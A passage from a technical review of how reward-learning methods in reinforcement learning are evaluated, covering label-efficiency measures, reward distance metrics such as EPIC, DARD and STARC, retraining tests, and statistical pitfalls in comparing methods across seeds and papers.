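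Fewer ties are useful only if the extra decisions aren't noise, so Diaz counted the pairs of systems that differed significantly under each measure. Diaz found statistically significant differences for 58.5% of pairs using success rate, 73.4% using partial progress, and 78.4% using the level-by-level rule. About three quarters of the improvement therefore comes from partial progress, which doesn't use time. Diaz also compared a model with itself and found no difference under any of the measures.

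The paper's most striking result is less convincing. Diaz added increasing amounts of noise to optimal policies for three small reinforcement-learning tasks, so the correct ranking was known. Success rate recovered only 12.8% of the true orderings, while the time-based rules recovered about 95%. But a noisy agent that still reaches the goal mainly takes longer, so this test suits measures that count time. Dividing success by the number of steps, a much older idea, recovered 91.8%.

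For reward learning, the easy remedy is to report the true return beside the success rate, since the true reward in most benchmarks already gives credit for partial progress. This helps most when nearly every run succeeds or nearly every run fails, because Diaz found that success rates separate systems worst in those cases. Adding speed is more doubtful. A teacher who wants a robot to handle glasses gently may prefer the slower of two successful runs, and a time-based measure would penalize a policy that had learned this preference. Diaz's example of misleading averages is also debatable. System A completes five tasks in an average of 7.2 steps, and system B completes four in an average of 7.75, even though B is faster on those four. But B is only one step faster on each and fails the fifth task, so many users would still choose A.

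### Measuring how far the labels go

A claim about label efficiency is a claim about a curve that plots final performance against the number of labels. Researchers usually reduce the curve to one number, such as performance at a fixed label budget, the number of labels needed to reach a performance threshold, or the area under the curve. Dividing the area by the range of budgets gives average performance. In the invented example below, each figure is a success rate in per cent.

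| Labels | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| 200 | 70 | 45 | 30 |
| 300 | 75 | 82 | 60 |
| 400 | 78 | 84 | 85 |
| 500 | 82 | 85 | 95 |
| Labels to reach 80% | 500 | 300 | 400 |
| Average under the curve | 72 | 66 | 57 |

With a fixed budget of 500 labels, C is best. B needs the fewest labels to reach 80%, and A has the largest area under its curve. The details of each measure matter as much as the choice of measure. With a budget of 100 labels, A is best. A also reaches 70% with the fewest labels, and only C reaches 90%. If the curves stayed flat from 500 to 1,000 labels and the average included that range, C would have the highest average, at 78.1 against 77.7 for A. Anyone who picks the measure after seeing the curves can therefore make any of the three methods win.

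Each measure suits a different reader. Someone who can collect exactly 200 labels needs the score at 200. Someone who must meet a minimum standard, such as a robot succeeding nine times out of ten, needs the threshold. The area is a reasonable summary when nobody knows the budget in advance, but it gives equal weight to budgets that few people would use.

Another problem with thresholds is that some runs never reach them. Tung and colleagues report that CRED converged to the true reward within 15 questions, and that the next best method took about 25 when it converged. Averaging only the successful runs would make the weaker method look better than it is. A fairer report gives both the share of runs that reached the threshold and the number of labels they took.

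Each point on such a curve should also come from a separate training run that continues to the end. If the score for 100 labels is instead read partway through a 500-label run, it may be low because the agent has had too little training, not too few labels. In PEBBLE's settings for the walker, with 50 labels every 20,000 steps, the agent has trained for no more than about 40,000 steps when the hundredth label arrives.

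### Labels are not steps

Efficiency in environment steps is different from efficiency in labels, but it can be mistaken for it. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) gave every HalfCheetah agent 2,000 comparisons and varied only how long it practised while the labels were coming in, up to 8 million steps in total. Agents with more practice earned higher true returns. If one paper had used 1 million steps and another 8 million, the second paper's method would have appeared to use labels more efficiently.

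The remedy is to fix one quantity and vary the other. If two methods reach 80% success with 500 labels, but one needs 200,000 steps and the other a million, they are equally efficient in labels. The difference in steps may still matter a great deal. The extra 800,000 steps take some computing time in a simulator, but on a real robot that takes ten actions a second, they add 22 hours of operation, and someone may have to stand by and reset the scene.

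### Predicting preferences the model hasn't seen

The simplest test of the reward itself uses preference labels set aside before training. For each pair of segments, the reward model adds up its predicted rewards within each segment, and the test counts how often the teacher preferred the segment with the higher total. Random guessing gives 50%. The test doesn't require knowing the true reward, so it works when the teachers are real people. Reward-model benchmarks for language models use this kind of test.

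Accuracy depends on which pairs are in the test. Telling a run from a fall is easy, and a model may get 95% of such pairs right but do little better than chance on pairs of competent runs, which are the ones that matter late in training. The teacher's mistakes also limit the accuracy that can be measured. If the teacher reverses 10% of the answers at random, even the true reward will match only 90% of them. And with only 50 labels in total, keeping some for testing leaves fewer for training.

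The more serious objection, made by Skalse, Motwani and colleagues in *STARC* (2023), is that accuracy holds only for data like the test data, and an agent that optimises the reward soon behaves in ways that the data doesn't cover. Eric Michaud, Adam Gleave and Stuart Russell give an example in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020). They trained a reward model on the true reward in a small grid world, using an expert's runs. Its output closely matched the true reward in that world. In an altered version, it gave about 0 for reaching a goal that was worth 1, a fault that no test set from the first world would have revealed.

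Differences in reward model accuracy have not always matched differences in policy scores. In Shin and colleagues' small maze, equally accurate reward models led to different policy scores, and Zhou and Biyik's more accurate models did not lead to better policies.

### EPIC: measuring the distance to the true reward

On a benchmark, researchers know the true reward and can compare the learned one with it directly. They can't just subtract one from the other, though. Doubling every reward produces a large difference but leaves the best policy as it was. The same holds for potential shaping, which changes a reward to

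$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\Phi$ assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and pays the gain back when it leaves. The $h$ terms in AIRL are an example.

Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison) to ignore both kinds of change. The first step removes the shaping by replacing each reward with

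$$r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\,\bar m$$

Here $m(s)$ is the average reward for taking a random action in state $s$ and moving to a randomly drawn state, and $\bar m$ is the average of $m$ over all states. The two middle terms cancel the shaping, and the last term removes a constant.

A two-state example shows how the terms cancel. The true reward is zero everywhere, state 1 has potential 0, state 2 has potential 10, and $\gamma = 0.9$. After shaping, moving from state 1 to state 2 earns 9 and moving back earns −10. Staying in state 1 earns 0 and staying in state 2 earns −1. Averaged over staying and leaving, the shaped reward is 4.5 from state 1, −5.5 from state 2 and −0.5 overall. For the move from state 1 to state 2, the formula gives $9 + 0.9\times(-5.5) - 4.5 - 0.9\times(-0.5) = 0$, which is the true reward.

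The second step takes a sample of transitions, calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards, and turns it into a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Perfectly correlated rewards have a distance of 0, uncorrelated ones 0.71, and opposite ones 1. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so doubling a reward doesn't change the distance.

If rewards depend only on the state the agent arrives in, the first step just subtracts a constant, so a plain correlation is enough to compare two rewards. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this shortcut to compare true goal-based rewards with rewards from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a text.

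### Do these distances predict the policy's return?

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a maze where the agent has to get round a wall. They learned rewards in several ways, trained new policies on each reward, and repeated the training with the wall moved. In the table, one distance column uses transitions sampled from random actions, and the other uses transitions from a mixture of random and expert behaviour.

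| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, mixture | Return, same maze | Return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression on true rewards | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

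"Mirage" is the misleading reward mentioned above. It matches the true reward except near one false goal, where it gives more reward than the real goal does. Random actions seldom lead there, so when the distance is computed on transitions from random actions, Mirage appears closer to the true reward than any learned reward, although it trains terrible policies. Computing the distance on the mixture reveals the problem. An EPIC distance therefore means little unless the paper also reports which transitions were used to compute it.

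Except for Mirage, the distances separate the good rewards from the bad ones, even with the wall moved. They are less useful for ranking good rewards. The reward learned from preferences is about twice as far from the true reward as the regression reward is, but its policies did about as well as the regression reward's in the first maze and slightly better in the second.

A small EPIC distance also provably limits how much return an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward, but the limit is very loose in practice. With rewards of −1 or 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and an ideal sample of transitions, a distance of 0.125 allows a loss of 200, which is the difference between earning 1 at every step and earning −1 at every step.

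A more practical weakness of EPIC is that it pairs states at random, so it evaluates the reward model on impossible moves, such as a robot arm jumping across its workspace in one step. A neural network that wasn't trained on such moves may output anything for them. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) introduces DARD, a distance that changes EPIC's first step by drawing the next states from a model of the environment, so nearly all the transitions are possible.

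The researchers tested both distances on Reacher, the two-jointed arm. Policies trained on a regression reward earned 82.3, and policies trained on a preference reward only 32.8. With transitions from random actions, EPIC wrongly ranked the preference reward closer to the true reward (0.165 against 0.182), while DARD correctly ranked the regression reward closer (0.050 against 0.064). When they trained the regression model on randomly paired states as well, its EPIC distance fell to 0.027 while its policies did about as well as before, which supports their diagnosis. The size of a DARD distance still gives little idea of how much return an agent will lose, since a difference of 0.014 accompanied a loss of about 50 points. DARD also works badly where neighbouring transitions all earn nearly the same reward, as with a smooth reward for closeness to a goal, because noise in the reward model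 then dominates the comparison.

STARC (standardised reward comparison), by Skalse and colleagues, removes one more difference that can't affect behaviour. If an action leads to either of two states with equal chance, rewards of 2 and 0 for the two outcomes are as good as 1 and 1, since the agent can't choose between them. One version of STARC replaces the reward of each transition with

$$c(r)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\left[r(s,a,S') + \gamma V^{\pi}(S')\right] - V^{\pi}(s)$$

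which is the advantage of the action under some fixed policy $\pi$, such as a random one. It then rescales both results to the same size and measures the distance between them. For finite environments, Skalse and colleagues prove that a small STARC distance is both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, relative to the full range of possible returns. EPIC has no such guarantee.

They also measured how well each distance tracked the loss from optimising the wrong reward, using 49,152 pairs of random rewards in environments with 32 states. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC. STARC's lead is moderate, and random rewards in such small environments don't have the same faults as neural networks trained on 50 labels.

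STARC was harder to estimate in Reacher. The distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it should be 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second, lesser target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the reversed true reward. This order is right, so the estimates can still rank methods, but they can't show whether a particular reward is close enough.

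A learned reward's closeness to the true reward doesn't fully determine how well policies trained on it perform, as Metz and colleagues also found. In another experiment by McKinney and colleagues, on a grid with 100 cells, longer training made the learned reward worse as measured by EPIC, but new policies trained on it did as well as before.

### When there is no true reward to compare with

EPIC, DARD and STARC need a reference reward, which a person teaching a robot doesn't have. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, introduced by Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, needs only a person's rankings of behaviour. It checks each pair that the person has ranked against the ranking implied by the reward and the discount factor:

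$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs on which the reward and the person agree, and $Q$ is the number on which they disagree. $X_0$ counts the pairs that only the reward ties, and $Y_0$ counts the pairs that only the person ties. With seven agreements, two disagreements and one pair that only the person called equal, the coefficient is $5/\sqrt{9\times 10}$, or 0.53. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

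Without ties, the coefficient is twice the accuracy minus 1, so 90% accuracy becomes 0.8. It therefore shares the main weakness of held-out accuracy, which is that it covers only the behaviour in the sample. Besides its treatment of ties, it adds the option of ranking gambles. Suppose a safe drive is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time is worth 4, which is better than staying parked. If a crash were worth −100, the same policy would be worth −1, and staying parked would be better. Both rewards rank the three single outcomes identically, so only a comparison that includes the risky policy can distinguish them.

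Muslimani and colleagues prove that reward shaping doesn't affect the coefficient over an infinite horizon if all the behaviour being compared has the same distribution of starting states. Clips cut from different moments of an episode don't meet that condition. The version of the coefficient in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) works on pairs of trajectories, so it is easy to compute from stored preference data.

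The evidence that the coefficient helps people is encouraging but narrow. Eleven reinforcement-learning practitioners chose between hand-written rewards for a small simulated world. When they could see the coefficient as well as the rewards, they were 41% more successful at picking rewards that trained good policies, and 82% preferred having it. Learned rewards are harder to evaluate. In Kharyal and colleagues' cheetah test, the reward with the better ranking score trained the worse policy. Ranking the same trajectories for every method would at least make such scores comparable.

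### Training a new policy on the finished reward

Papers on online methods usually report the score of the policy that learned alongside the reward. That policy has an advantage over a new policy trained on the finished reward. The teacher labelled its behaviour at each stage, so the reward model corrected the mistakes the policy was making at the time. A new policy gets only the last version of the reward and starts from random behaviour, which the later labels hardly cover.

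The maze experiment by Gleave and colleagues shows how large the difference can be. The policies AIRL trained along with its two rewards earned −5.4 and −5.1, as good as policies trained on the true reward. New policies trained on the same finished rewards, in the same maze, earned −27.3 and −30.7. AIRL is meant to recover a reusable reward, and someone who saw only the usual score would have wrongly concluded that it had.

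Methods that learn from preferences have the same problem. In their HalfCheetah experiment, McKinney and colleagues tested ten learned rewards for each amount of practice the original agents had during reward learning. They froze each reward, trained five new agents on it with the same algorithm, and scored them on the true reward. More practice improved the original agents but made the new ones worse. Anyone who looked only at the original agents would have chosen the settings that produced the least reusable rewards.

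The labelled segments probably explain this. With 8 million steps of practice, nearly all of them came from fast running, while with 1 million they ranged from poor to good. A reward model trained almost entirely on running may be unable to guide an agent that can't yet stand. McKinney and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and they didn't see the same effect in a small grid world.

In another of their grid worlds, the agent earns reward for staying in one of two rooms. The original agents rarely left that room, so the labels hardly covered the other one, and a single reward network sometimes assigned a high reward to places there by accident. Some new agents went to those places and earned almost nothing, while others did better than the originals. When the researchers averaged five reward networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original one. The original agents had performed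 about the same with one network as with five, so their scores did not reveal how much safer the averaged reward was.

The new agent's training time also matters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method that uses feedback to correct faulty hand-written rewards. New policies trained on the corrected rewards were nearly optimal in simulations of traffic control, blood-glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in the glucose task, performance got worse when policies trained for many more steps than the researchers had used while correcting the reward. They recommend training for the same number of steps, which is sensible advice for users, but a reward that fails under longer training still has errors that a more capable agent could find sooner.

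A new policy can also fail because the task is hard to learn, so the retraining test needs a comparison agent trained on the true reward for the same number of steps. Offline methods already train their policy on a finished reward, so their usual score is partly a retraining test. It is a mild one, because a pessimistic algorithm keeps the agent near the recordings and away from places where the reward might be wrong. For online methods, retraining takes computing time but no further labels, so a small feedback budget doesn't justify skipping it.

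## When does a reported improvement hold up?

Every score for a policy or a reward comes from a limited number of training runs, and two runs of the same program on the same task can end very differently. One reason is that a reinforcement-learning agent produces its own training data. A simulated robot that happens to stumble forwards in its first few minutes learns from moving, while one that falls over gets most of its data from lying on the floor. Reward learning adds another source of chance, because the agent's early behaviour also determines which clips the teacher sees. Researchers therefore train each method with several random seeds and average the scores, but they often use only three or five seeds because training takes a lot of compute.

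Suppose one run in five of some method fails completely and the others succeed 92% of the time. A researcher who trains it with three seeds has a 51% chance of seeing no failures. That chance falls to 33% with five seeds, 11% with ten and 3% with sixteen. If a "new method" and its "baseline" were both this same program, trained with three seeds each, then half the time only one of them would have any failed runs, and their average success rates would differ by 30 points or more.

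### The interquartile mean and its interval

Rishabh Agarwal, Max Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommended the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the runs and averages the rest. It is less sensitive to a single extreme run than the mean is, and it uses more of the data than the median does.

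Suppose ten runs have success rates of 0, 0, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95, 1 and 1. Their mean is 0.735. The interquartile mean leaves out the lowest and highest quarters. A quarter of ten is 2.5, which standard software rounds down to two, so it averages the middle six runs and gives 0.892. (Giving the third and eighth runs half weight instead would give 0.895.) This figure describes the runs that worked, and a reader who sees only 0.892 can't tell that two of the ten runs never succeeded.

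Agarwal and colleagues also recommended a bootstrap interval, which does reveal the problem here. A program draws ten runs at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and calculates their interquartile mean. It repeats this thousands of times, and the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. In this example the interval is roughly 0.45 to 0.95, because some draws contain five failed runs. Plotting every run, as Kharyal and colleagues do in their learning curves, shows the problem more directly.

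When a benchmark has several tasks, the program resamples each task's runs separately, so every draw has the same number of runs per task. But pooling tasks in one interquartile mean can hide poor results on an entire task. With four tasks and ten runs each, the lowest quarter could be all ten runs on the hardest task, which would then be excluded from the score. Lee and colleagues avoid this by reporting each task separately, and they also report the mean, the median and the average shortfall from a target score.

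None of this makes a study with three runs reliable. A bootstrap draw has a 1 in 27 (3.7%) chance of consisting of the worst run three times, and the same chance for the best run. Both exceed the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out at each end, so the interval runs from the worst run to the best. That range contains the median of all possible runs only 75% of the time.

The OPRL paper shows how much the choice of average can matter when there are three runs. The table gives the lead, in normalised points, of disagreement-based questions over random ones.

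| Task | Lead in the mean | Lead in the interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 15.3 | 6.7 |
| Medium maze | 14.8 | 0.8 |
| HalfCheetah, random recordings | 17.6 | 2.3 |
| Kitchen | 25.4 | 63.3 |
| Flow-Merge | −21.1 | not reported |

With three runs, the middle score is $2q-m$, where $m$ is the mean and $q$ is the interquartile mean. In the medium maze this gives 109.6 for random questions and 96.4 for disagreement, assuming that both averages use the same runs and scale, so the typical run was better with random questions. Disagreement has the higher mean because one of the random-question runs failed almost completely. That failure could reflect a real weakness of random questions, but one run isn't enough to tell.

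### How large a difference can each study detect?

A t-test compares the difference between two averages with the variation from run to run. The table below gives the true difference that the test would detect 80% of the time. The last column uses a standard deviation of 200 points between runs on a task with a maximum score of 1,000. Kharyal and colleagues report similar spreads for several methods on the walking task. The figures are approximate because real scores don't follow the bell curve that the test assumes.

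| Study | Runs per method | Difference in standard deviations | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues | 3 | 3.1 | 615 |
| Kharyal and colleagues, threshold 0.05 | 5 | 2.0 | 405 |
| Kharyal and colleagues, threshold 0.0125 | 5 | 2.6 | 530 |
| Lee and colleagues | 10 | 1.3 | 265 |
| Brown and colleagues | 16 | 1.0 | 205 |

Detecting a 100-point lead on such a task would take about 64 runs per method. Small studies sometimes find a significant lead when the true lead is small, but they then usually overestimate it. With five runs per method, the observed difference has to be around 290 points to be significant at the 0.05 level, which is nearly three times a true lead of 100.

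Kharyal and colleagues compared R4 with four other methods on each task. With four independent tests at the 0.05 threshold, the risk of at least one false positive is 18.5%, so they divided the threshold by four, which keeps the risk below 5% for each task and measure. The correction is sound, but it means a difference must be larger for five runs to detect it. It also doesn't cover the whole paper, which has 48 of these comparisons across six tasks and two measures. Even at the corrected threshold of 0.0125, the risk of at least one false positive in 48 independent tests is 45%.

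Error bars are also hard to compare between papers. Kharyal and colleagues print standard deviations, Lee and colleagues 95% intervals for their averages, and Brown and colleagues standard errors, which are the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. With 16 runs, a standard deviation of 200 becomes a standard error of 50, so the same results look four times as tight. (Brown and colleagues write that they divided the variance by that square root, which is almost certainly a slip in the wording.)

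### Repeated scores are not extra runs

The number of values in a test matters as much as the threshold. Kharyal and colleagues report a p-value of 0.005 for R4's 109-point lead over QPA on the walking task. Given their reported averages and spreads, five values per method would give a p-value of about 0.43, while 50 would give 0.005. Only two other final-return comparisons in the online experiments have p-values that don't round to zero, and both also match what 50 values per method would give.

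The most likely explanation is that the test used ten scores from each of the five runs. Ten scores from a lucky run give a good estimate of that run's performance, but little evidence about whether the next run will do as well. The test should have used one average score per run.

The tests on performance over all of training match five values, so they are more trustworthy. Kharyal and colleagues write that R4 learned significantly faster than every baseline on three of the six tasks, but by their own p-values and corrected threshold, that holds only for Humanoid-stand. On Cheetah-run, for instance, the p-value against PEBBLE is 0.027, above that threshold. The evidence that R4 beats RbRL, the other rating-based method, is stronger. The Hopper test in the user study matches six values, one for each participant, and R4's lead there has a p-value of 0.0055.

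### Choices that favour the new method

More seeds don't help if one method gets more tuning than the other. Researchers usually know their own method best and spend the most time tuning it. Suppose they try ten equally good configurations, with three runs each and a standard deviation of 200 points between runs. By chance, the highest-scoring configuration will look about 178 points better than it is, on average. If they try only one configuration of the baseline, this difference looks like an improvement. In a fair comparison, researchers try the same number of configurations for each method, report that number, and score the chosen configurations on new seeds.

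Tuning every algorithm equally can still be unrealistic if it relies on the true return, which a person teaching a robot doesn't have. Lee and colleagues presumably tuned this way. Researchers can instead choose settings on some tasks and keep them fixed on others, or choose them with held-out labels that count towards the budget. In the LEOPARD comparison, Brown and colleagues used the true return to pick the best training length for the baselines but not for LEOPARD, which helped the baselines.

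Re-implementing a baseline can weaken or strengthen it. The LEOPARD comparison uses a cut-down version of AILP, whereas PrefPPO adds to the 2017 method, so each score applies only to the modified version. In a fair report, researchers first reproduce a published score with the original code, then show results for the original and modified versions side by side.

Testing only one feedback budget can also unintentionally make a method look better than it is. Shin and colleagues started with 50 labelled pairs on HalfCheetah. When they also tried 25 and 100, choosing pairs by disagreement still beat choosing them at random, but by less, so the default budget suited their method best of the three. They also varied the number of questions per round. Doubling it from 10 to 20 lowered the score with disagreement from 41.6 to 32.5, even though the reward model had more labels. They attribute this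 to having tuned other settings, such as the number of training iterations, for 10 questions per round.

A reported improvement can also depend on when researchers stop asking questions. In the small maze, reward models trained on random and disagreement-based questions predicted new labels equally well after five rounds. After ten rounds, the models trained on disagreement-based questions predicted 91.6% of labels correctly, compared with 86.7% for those trained on random questions. Reporting results at several question budgets would let readers see such changes, provided the settings don't suit only one of those budgets.

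Reported scores also rise if researchers use the best point in training instead of the end. Suppose a policy's measured return fluctuates around 700 with a standard deviation of 50, and researchers measure it 20 times. The highest measurement will be about 793 on average, although the policy never improved. Kharyal and colleagues avoid this by averaging the last 100 episodes. Researchers who need to select the best checkpoint should do so without using the true reward, then score that checkpoint on new episodes.

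Removing outliers can have a similar effect. Deleting the two failed runs from the ten-run example raises the mean from 0.735 to 0.919. Brown and colleagues removed Cliff Walking runs in which the agent walked off the cliff many times before learning not to. They disclosed this, and they removed more runs from the sequential baseline than from LEOPARD, so the removals didn't create LEOPARD's lead over that baseline. But those falls are part of how the methods behave, so a fair report includes every run and the number of failures. If it also gives a trimmed result, it trims the same share from both ends for every method.

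### Can PEBBLE's scores be compared across papers?

If a baseline scored about the same everywhere, readers could use it to compare new methods from different papers. B-Pref and the R4 paper both include PEBBLE on Walker-walk, which makes it the obvious candidate, but the published details don't allow a comparison at the same budget.

| Detail | Lee and colleagues | Kharyal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
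| PEBBLE's score | Plotted only, as a share of SAC's return | 246 out of 1,000 |
| Total labels | 500, 1,000 or 2,000 | Not stated |
| Labels per session | 50, 100 or 200 | 10 |
| Steps between sessions | 20,000 | Not stated |
| Runs | 10 | 5 |
| Average | Interquartile mean | Mean |

The most serious omission is that Kharyal and colleagues don't report the total number of labels. If their sessions also came every 20,000 steps, their million-step run could fit about 50 sessions, or 500 labels. If they stopped collecting labels sooner, PEBBLE had fewer labels than in any of B-Pref's runs, which could explain a low score.

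Poor tuning of the policy learner is a less likely explanation on this task. Kharyal and colleagues used default settings, but the learning rate, network size and batch size they list for SAC on Walker-walk match those Lee and colleagues found by tuning.

Even with equal budgets, the mean and the interquartile mean could differ widely. PEBBLE reports a mean of 246 with a standard deviation of 214. Four runs at 140 and one at 670 would give nearly the same mean and standard deviation, but an interquartile mean of 140. B-Pref's scores also need converting to returns, because they are shares of SAC's return, which the paper gives only as a curve. A score of 0.8 means a return of 760 if SAC earned 950, but 640 if SAC earned 800. A table of raw returns for every run, with the total number of labels and the session schedule, would remove all of these obstacles.

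### Checking the text against the tables

Shin and colleagues write in the conclusion of the OPRL paper that disagreement-based questions beat random ones on all five of the tasks they selected. But their results table shows random questions ahead on Flow-Merge, and an earlier passage correctly reports that random questions did best there. The interquartile means in the appendix don't resolve this contradiction because they exclude Flow-Merge.

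Four wins out of five tasks are weak evidence that choosing questions by disagreement is better. If the two methods were equally good and each task were a coin toss, disagreement would still win at least four tasks about 19% of the time, but all five only about 3% of the time.

Shin and colleagues write that disagreement performed best with human labels in their user study, scoring 122.6 when all six people's answers were pooled. Random questions scored 122.5 on the same pool. When the researchers trained on each person's labels separately, random questions did better for four of the six people, and for a fifth the scores differed by only 0.01.
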